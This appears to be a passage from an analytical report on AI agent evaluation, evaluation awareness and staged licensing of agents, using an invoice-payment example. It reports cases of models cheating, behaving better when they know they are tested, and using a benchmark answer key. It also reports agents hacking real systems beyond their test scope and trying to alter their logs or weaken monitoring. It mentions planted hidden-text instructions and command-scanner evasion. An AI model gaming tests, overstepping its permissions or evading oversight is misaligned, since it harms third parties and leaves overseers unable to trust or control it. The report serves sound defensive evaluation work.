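Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the quantity that a tester would need to know:

evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in test-like settings − rate in ordinary use

Suppose a developer will release a model only if it schemes in less than 10% of cases in use. A model that schemes in 5% of test cases seems to pass, but if it schemes 20 percentage points more often in use than in tests, its rate in use is 25% and it should have failed.

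Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score can't reveal how much a model's behavior differs between test-like settings and other settings. Over an equal mix of the two, a model that always behaves well in test-like settings and never elsewhere scores 50%, the same as a model that behaves well half the time everywhere. More test cases don't help, since the only way to tell the models apart is to compare their scores in each setting.

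Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research altered a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they inserted such thoughts.

An easier way is to tell the model it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, 2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

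| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

On the author's full benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next-best model in about 30%. But when the author tried a task from an ordinary coding benchmark that happened to have loopholes, Fable 5.2 exploited them. It may have learned to avoid obvious traps more than to avoid cheating. The author calls these results tentative, and the added line may have worked partly by making clear that a shortcut was unwelcome.

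A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of ability. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Its score therefore overstated how well it could research a question without an answer key.

### Incidents that testing did not prevent

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the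 model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers against dismissing a model's bad conduct on the grounds that it thought everything was a game. The incident shows why, since the model was wrong about what was real.

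Earlier testing had given little warning. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. Those tasks measure what a model can do, and they were too easy to establish even an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. They did not predict whether it would attack strangers.

Four more incidents happened in exercises that one outside partner had built for Anthropic. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it, and it broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The search had overlooked a batch of transcripts with internet access, and the fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million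 transcripts and found nothing else as serious. For seven months, a count of known incidents would have been too low, and unnoticed harm of this kind weakens the rule of three.

After these disclosures, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Accidents prompted the change, though ideally a test would have done so.

OpenAI has published reports of its own agents misbehaving, including attempts to alter their own logs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Whatever tests those agents had undergone did not lead the company to prevent this conduct. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its own incident as one of several across the industry. Nobody can calculate a rate of misbehavior from these incidents, because no one has published how many comparable tasks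 agents completed without trouble, and companies that look harder will find more incidents. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) offers some reassurance, reporting that the agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence behind and that current models still seem bad at hiding what they have done.

### Agents in groups

Nearly all of these tests examine one model at a time, but companies increasingly run many agents together. An agent that sees other agents' work may copy their shortcuts, which it can't do when tested alone.

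Testing AI agents one at a time could greatly understate how often they cheat in groups. As an invented example, suppose an agent cheats in 2% of tasks when alone, and a company puts 20 such agents on a shared job. The chance that at least one starts to cheat is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If half of the others then copy it, about 18% of the agents' work will involve cheating on average, roughly nine times the rate in the test. Real teams may cheat less, since agents don't always see each other's work. But a company that plans to give its agents more authority based on solo tests should first test them in the groups in which they will work.

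### Do people know whether the AI helps them?

Even a perfect forecast of a model's conduct would not show whether the model helps its users do better work. METR tested this for programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI.

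| | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. It is clearer that the participants misjudged the effect. Outside experts in economics and machine learning did no better, predicting time savings of nearly 40%. The health workers in Nigeria made a similar misjudgement when they praised advice that barely improved their plans.

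The slowdown is out of date, because coding tools have improved a great deal since early 2025. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers would no longer take part if they had to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. The trial therefore tended to miss the work that AI speeds up most. A company that wants a fair comparison has to make it early, while its staff are still willing to do the same work without AI.

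## A ladder of evidence for general-purpose AI agents

An organization that uses an AI agent has to decide which actions the agent may take without asking anyone. A forecast of how often the underlying model misbehaves, such as the one OpenAI's Deployment Simulation produces, gives only part of the answer because it averages over everything people ask the model to do. A payments office needs to know specifically whether the agent can pay its suppliers' invoices, up to what amount, and with which checks. In 2026 several groups proposed ways to settle such questions, mostly by letting an agent earn authority in stages.

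### Licensing a task instead of a model

A licence here means permission from whoever is accountable for the results, which may be an employer, a customer or a regulator. It should name a class of tasks and the agent's authority over them. For example, an invoice agent might be licensed to pay the firm's existing suppliers through transfers of up to $2,000 to bank accounts that have not changed in the past 90 days, with everything else going to a clerk.

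A model that is safe with one set of permissions can be dangerous with another. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act through their users' accounts, argues that permission to compare products should not include permission to pay for one. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) likewise define autonomy by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. They audited 22 systems that use language models to keep online services running. Fourteen gave advice, six could also investigate by themselves, and two could change the live service. Nobody had measured, in a controlled comparison, whether either of those two improved the live service.

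An agent's authority can also stop being justified when the agent has not changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose owner tested it in normal markets. After a crash, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply, so the software that controls permissions should lower the agent's limits or require approval for each trade. Orders authorized before the change may still be queued, so the software has to check them again just before they go to the broker. Shajari tried this only with a simulated broker.

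Software can enforce such limits, though not perfectly. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, describe a program from their company, Pheo, that checks each command an agent is about to run. The program recognised the plain command for downloading a program and running it, but missed all three versions that split the job into separate steps. A limit of $2,000 per payment has the same weakness if the agent can pay a large invoice in instalments, so the agent also needs a daily limit. If the agent hands part of a job to another agent, it should pass on only the permissions that part needs, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends.

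### The case for licensing whole models

The main drawback of task licences is that a general-purpose model would need more of them than anyone could run trials for. Many faults also come from the model rather than the task. If a model follows instructions hidden in a web page, every agent built on it may do so too. It takes less work for the developer to look for such faults once than for every customer to rediscover them.

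A task licence also depends on the agent staying within it. Claude Mythos 5's exercise covered only a simulated network, but the model's actions affected real organisations. Whether an agent stays within its limits depends partly on the model, so somebody has to test the model for this.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at Google, describes two stages of testing. The developer first tests the base model for general knowledge and safety, then tests each product for its intended users, with pass marks that depend on that product's risks. The same split would suit agents. A model should have to pass the general tests before it can get any licence, and should then have to earn each licence separately.

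### Seven rungs

| Rung | Claim it supports | Gate to pass | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Past tasks | The agent can do recorded tasks | Few enough errors on unseen tasks, with several runs of each | Any new version starts again here |
| 2. Tasks from other organizations | Its skill doesn't depend on one organization's habits | An acceptable result at the worst organization, not just on average | A kind of client that nobody has tested |
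| 3. Replay and simulated surroundings | It copes with the results of its own steps and with known dangers | It stops at every planted danger | A new tool or a newly discovered danger |
| 4. Shadow running beside people | It would choose the right actions on current work | The upper bound on harmful errors is no higher than the tolerated rate | A change in the work, such as a new invoicing system |
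| 5. Actions approved one by one | Its actions have the intended effect when a person checks them | The same bound, corrected for errors that reviewers miss | A serious error that got past a reviewer |
| 6. Randomized comparison | The work goes better with the agent than without it | A benefit on an outcome chosen in advance, with no more harm | More harm than in the comparison group |
| 7. Wider authority with sampled review | The results hold with less supervision | Few enough errors in random samples | Too many errors in a sample, or an action outside the limits |

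An agent goes back to the rung that tests whatever changed. It would return to shadow running if given a new invoicing system, and to approval of each action if the samples contained too many errors.

Several 2026 proposals contain parts of this ladder. Zhao and colleagues come closest, with a sequence that moves from fixed data to replay, a sandbox, shadow running and then a small live release. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals register clinical "skills", such as estimating fracture risk in a defined group of patients, instead of whole models. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) defines five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. In *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), an agent starts by watching an expert, then moves on to drafts, approved outputs and finally working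 alone.

| Stage | Zhao and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Khan and K S | Weber and Taneja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tasks from other organizations | No | No | No | No |
| Replay or simulation | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Shadow running | Yes | Yes | No | Agent watches but produces nothing |
| Approval of each action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Live comparison | Yes, randomized or not | Yes, randomized or not | No | No |
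| Work without approval of each action | Yes | No, doctors keep control | Yes | Yes |

The second rung comes from medicine, where models often did worse at new hospitals. The requirement for randomization also comes from medicine, where alerts for kidney injury looked better in non-randomized studies than in randomized ones. These two choices, along with the numerical gates and most of the rules for going back down the ladder, are a synthesis rather than part of any one proposal. Nobody has tested the ladder as a whole.

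Not every task needs all seven rungs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses into four tiers by how bad and how reversible a failure would be, with information retrieval at the bottom and healthcare at the top. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for agents in drug development, similarly bases controls on the agent's autonomy and the consequences for patients. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing whose agent can read files and edit the user's own without asking, but a person must approve every job it submits. Its developers say they would relax the approval requirement for a class of actions only with evidence that the agent can do them reliably.

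### Before the agent touches live work

An agent can do a task correctly on one run and cause damage on the next. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of a task that involved a change request. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 84% of the time, and eight runs, the number given to many of the other tasks, would show none about a quarter of the time.

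However, repeated runs of one task provide less evidence than the same number of separate tasks. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines a set of 32 tasks with eight runs each, in which runs of the same task had a similarity of 0.80. After adjusting for that similarity (the design effect), the 256 runs were worth only about 39 independent ones. A method that was meant to have at most a 5% chance of exceeding its error limit exceeded it 17.5% of the time. Testers should therefore run each task several times but judge the strength of the evidence by the number of tasks, not runs.

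The tester also has to check the agent's steps. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which systems named the right failing service in 76% of cases but found the complete set of causes in only 20.7%. The agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence too. Khan and K S studied 45 sessions in which one developer worked with coding agents. For 57.8% of the to-do items that an agent marked complete after editing code, no check had been run since the last edit.

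On the second rung, the invoice agent would process old invoices from firms whose records its developer had never used, with different languages, layouts and approval practices. The gate depends on the agent's results at the firm where it does worst, because an agent with a good average could still misread one client's invoices.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that replaying old work misses requests that people never made because the old system was too slow. An office that starts paying within minutes may attract invoices it never received before, including fraudulent ones. Simulated environments help because testers can plant such dangers in them. For the invoice agent, they might add a forged invoice with new bank details, a duplicate with a different number, and an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to pay at once.

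Live conditions still reveal faults a sandbox misses. In experiments on upgrades to embodied agents, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that shadow running caught an average of 17 further cases of drift from policy. It also caught eight cases of unstable retrying, a fault the sandbox had missed entirely.

### Shadow running: how much are 3,000 invoices worth?

Shadow running is silent mode for an agent. The agent prepares payments for live invoices, but software blocks the transfers. Clerks pay the invoices as usual, and another person reviews every case where the clerk and the agent differ. The 2026 survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* places this stage after the one in which testers deliberately attack the agent.

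The firm first has to define a harmful error, which here means paying the wrong account or amount, paying twice, or paying a fraudulent invoice. An unnecessary question to a clerk is not harmful, though an agent that asked about everything would be useless.

If the firm tolerates one harmful error in 1,000 payments, it needs about 3,000 clean cases by the rule of three. Taneja and Weber criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, because the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%.

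Now suppose the 3,000 cases come from 30 clients, with 100 invoices each. Invoices from one client share suppliers, layouts and habits, so an agent that gets one wrong is likely to get others wrong too. With a similarity of 0.05 between invoices from the same client, the design effect is

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05 = 5.95

The 3,000 cases therefore provide only as much evidence as about 500 independent ones (3,000 / 5.95), and the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.6%. A firm that makes 10,000 payments a month could have 60 harmful errors instead of the ten it was willing to accept.

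Collecting more invoices from the same clients would hardly help.

| Clients | Invoices from each | Total | Worth, in independent cases | Upper bound on harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 504 | 0.6% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 589 | 0.5% |
| 180 | 100 | 18,000 | 3,025 | 0.1% |
| 435 | 10 | 4,350 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

At this similarity, 30 clients provide the equivalent of at most 30 / 0.05 = 600 independent cases, however many invoices they supply. The developer therefore needs more clients. Ten invoices from each of 435 clients would be enough.

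The similarity figure is uncertain because the developer can't measure how much harmful errors cluster from a run that had none. The developer has to estimate it from more common and milder mistakes, such as misread dates. The original 3,000 cases would give a bound of 0.3% if the true figure were 0.02, and 1.1% if it were 0.10.

Comparing the agent with clerks also misses any mistake that both make. If a forged invoice fools both, they agree and nobody looks further. Suppliers' statements and complaints will expose some of these mistakes weeks later, so the firm should wait for them before it counts a case as clean. If the firm still catches only half of the harmful errors, it needs twice as many cases.

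### From approval to sampled review

On the fifth rung, the agent makes real payments, but a clerk approves each one. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a similar "trial" mode with full review. This stage tests parts of the job that shadow running leaves out, such as what the agent does when the bank rejects a transfer.

A clean record at this stage may mean that the agent is good or that the clerk has stopped checking its work. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this problem and recommend occasionally planting errors. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) also proposes recording how long each reviewer takes, how often they reject something, and how often they open the supporting evidence.

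The promotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice* requires an agent's correction rate to be lower than it was three review periods earlier, so an agent that never needed correcting could never advance. A fixed upper bound on harmful errors avoids this flaw.

For the sixth rung, the firm randomly assigns each client's invoices either to the agent, with a clerk approving its payments, or to a clerk alone. Because both groups include invoices from every client, differences between clients largely cancel out. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, detecting a fall in late payments from 10% to 8% would take about 6,400 invoices, while detecting a fall in harmful errors from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 94,000. The firm can therefore find out fairly quickly whether the agent helps, but for rare harm it must rely on the earlier bound and continued checking.

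Such live comparisons are feasible for some agents. Zhao and colleagues found one system in the wider literature with controlled evidence of better results, Narya, which acts to prevent virtual machine failures in the cloud. Its developers limited it to a small set of actions and measured the results automatically over 15 months.

At the seventh rung, the agent pays without approval and reviewers check a random sample. The sample has to be random because choosing what to review by stated confidence could easily let a confident mistake through. An example policy in *CHAP*, for instance, lets reviewers skip or only sample non-critical work when the stated confidence is at least 85%. Once the agent has reached this rung, the firm can raise the payment limit or add a new kind of invoice, but it should change one thing at a time so it knows what caused any new errors.

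The rule for demotion can be simple. For example, reviewers could check 200 payments a week and, if they find two harmful errors, again require approval for every payment the agent makes.

| True rate of harmful errors | Chance of demotion in a given week |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the tolerated rate) | 1.7% |
| 1% | 60% |

An agent at the tolerated rate would lose its authority by chance about once a year, but one whose rate had risen to ten times that level would most likely lose it within two weeks.

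Demotion should be automatic, but a person should decide on each promotion. *Making Agents More Consistent* recommends this, as do Taneja and Weber. A mistaken promotion may do much more harm than a mistaken demotion, which takes up some clerks' time. Some actions should never leave the fifth rung. In Taneja and Weber's system, 13 of 33 classes of action always need approval, however good the agent's record. The invoice agent should likewise always need approval to change a supplier's bank details.

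### When a new version voids the old evidence

Xu and colleagues would treat any change to a model, its instructions, its knowledge base or its rules as a new version. New models arrive every few months, so an agent could be undergoing retesting most of the time.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes how to do the retesting. The developer freezes the new version and runs it on fresh cases that nobody used to build it. The new version must be clearly better than the current one at something that matters, and not much worse than a fixed reference version at anything on a protected list. The fixed reference prevents the slow decline that could affect successive fracture detectors. The developer may replace the reference only after comparing the new one with the old, and keeps a running total of the losses allowed at each replacement.

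Lonkar also simulated what happens when the grader scores updates too highly. The harmful updates lowered true performance by 0.10, but the grader overrated them by 0.25, so they looked like improvements. A test that relied on the grader without checking it accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. A test that first checked the grader against a trusted procedure accepted none, but it also rejected about a third of the good updates when each part of the test used 5,000 cases. Lonkar did not test a real agent.

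Some evidence from an agent's old version can still save work when testing a new one. Suppose both versions process the same 20,000 fresh invoices and prepare identical payments for 19,600 of them. The new version makes the same mistakes as the old one on those invoices, so reviewers need to examine only the other 400. The old version can keep its licence and continue working in the meantime. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or memory is harder to assess because it may be a different version every day. The simplest solution is to forbid such changes while the licence lasts.

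### Harms that no sample can rule out

To show that a disaster happens less than once in ten million payments, a firm would need about 30 million payments without one, which would take 250 years at 10,000 a month. The same problem arises in testing self-driving cars. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in severe crashes. One study of Waymo's cars that the paper discusses covered 7.14 million.

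The better approach is to limit the damage. If the bank's software stops the agent from transferring more than $20,000 a day, a complete failure costs a client at most that much each day, whatever its cause. Engineers can test that limit directly in an afternoon. A one-day delay before each transfer would also give people time to cancel it. This matters because, as Lonkar points out, restoring an earlier version of an agent does not undo what the later one did.

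Some tasks have no such limit. An agent that controls part of a power grid might do enormous damage with a single permitted action. A person would always have to approve such actions, and that would help only if the person could recognise a dangerous one.

### One fault in every office at once

Two agents with the same error rate of 1 in 1,000 can fail in very different ways. One might get every thousandth payment wrong, while the other makes no mistakes for 999 days and then gets every payment wrong on the thousandth, perhaps because a popular accounting program changed its invoice format overnight. A 100-day trial of the second agent would have a 90% chance of finding no errors. If hundreds of firms used the same model, it would fail at all of them on the same day.

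A developer can reduce the danger by sending updates to a few clients at a time and by capping payments both for each client and across all clients. A second agent that checks the first is less useful than it seems if both run on the same model. Zhao and colleagues warn that agents may agree because they share a false assumption, and recommend varied checks, including checks by software that follows fixed rules. For example, a rule that blocks payments to unfamiliar accounts would still work if every copy of the model failed at once.

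### Agents that behave differently when someone is watching

An agent may notice that its transfers never go through, or that an invoice looks like a trap. If it then acts more carefully, its results on the third, fourth and fifth rungs will all make it look safer than it is. Evaluation awareness is therefore a bigger problem for the ladder than for a single test.

Random review after payment is the best protection, because the agent can't tell from the invoice or the software which payments a reviewer will check. The firm can also compare error rates between payments that a clerk had to approve and payments that went straight out, using reviewers who don't know which are which. If the error rate were 0.1% with approval and 0.3% without, detecting the difference would take about 16,000 payments. For the comparison to be fair, reviewers have to score what the agent proposed before the clerk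 corrected it.

This would not expose an agent that misbehaves only in some rare situation. To guard against that, the firm would again have to depend on limits the agent can't change.

### What waiting costs

Paying an invoice by hand might take a clerk three minutes. At 10,000 invoices a month, that is 500 hours, or $15,000 at $30 an hour. Suppose the firm has reached the bound of 0.6% and could either switch the agent on or test it for another month. In the worst plausible case, the agent would make 60 harmful errors a month. If the clerks make ten, waiting prevents at most 50, so another month of testing is worth its cost only if a harmful error costs more than $300 on average. A duplicate payment that a supplier returns the next day costs much less than that, while a transfer to a criminal may cost the full $2,000.

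Too many gates can also defeat their purpose. Taneja and Weber argue that people eventually switch off a control that interrupts them at every important action. The ladder reduces both problems because the agent is useful before it reaches the top. On the fifth rung, it already does most of the work on each invoice, and the clerk spends perhaps 30 seconds instead of three minutes.

### Who could require this now

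A business can demand most of the evidence on the ladder today without any new law, because it decides whether to give an agent access to its bank account. Small firms have less bargaining power and too few invoices to test an agent on their own, so they would depend on results that the developer pools across clients. Utah's prescribing pilots are the closest any government has come to issuing a task licence.

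The European Union's main powers apply to models. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Commission could use these powers to examine whether a model stays within its limits, and that ability is the strongest reason for licensing whole models. But the powers would not require a payments office to run an agent in shadow mode first. An invoice agent probably doesn't count as a high-risk system, so the Act's duties for those systems wouldn't apply.

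The Commission may soon make its first serious use of the powers. According to a December 4 Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters, it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) describes an earlier stage, in October, when the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

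Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could act when a model harms a customer after release, but not when the same model breaks into a stranger's network during a test. If they are wrong, developers will have a strong reason to contain their tests properly, but also some reason to run fewer dangerous tests. A rule that penalised poor containment, and not the discovery of bad behaviour, would still encourage containment without giving developers much more reason to avoid dangerous tests.
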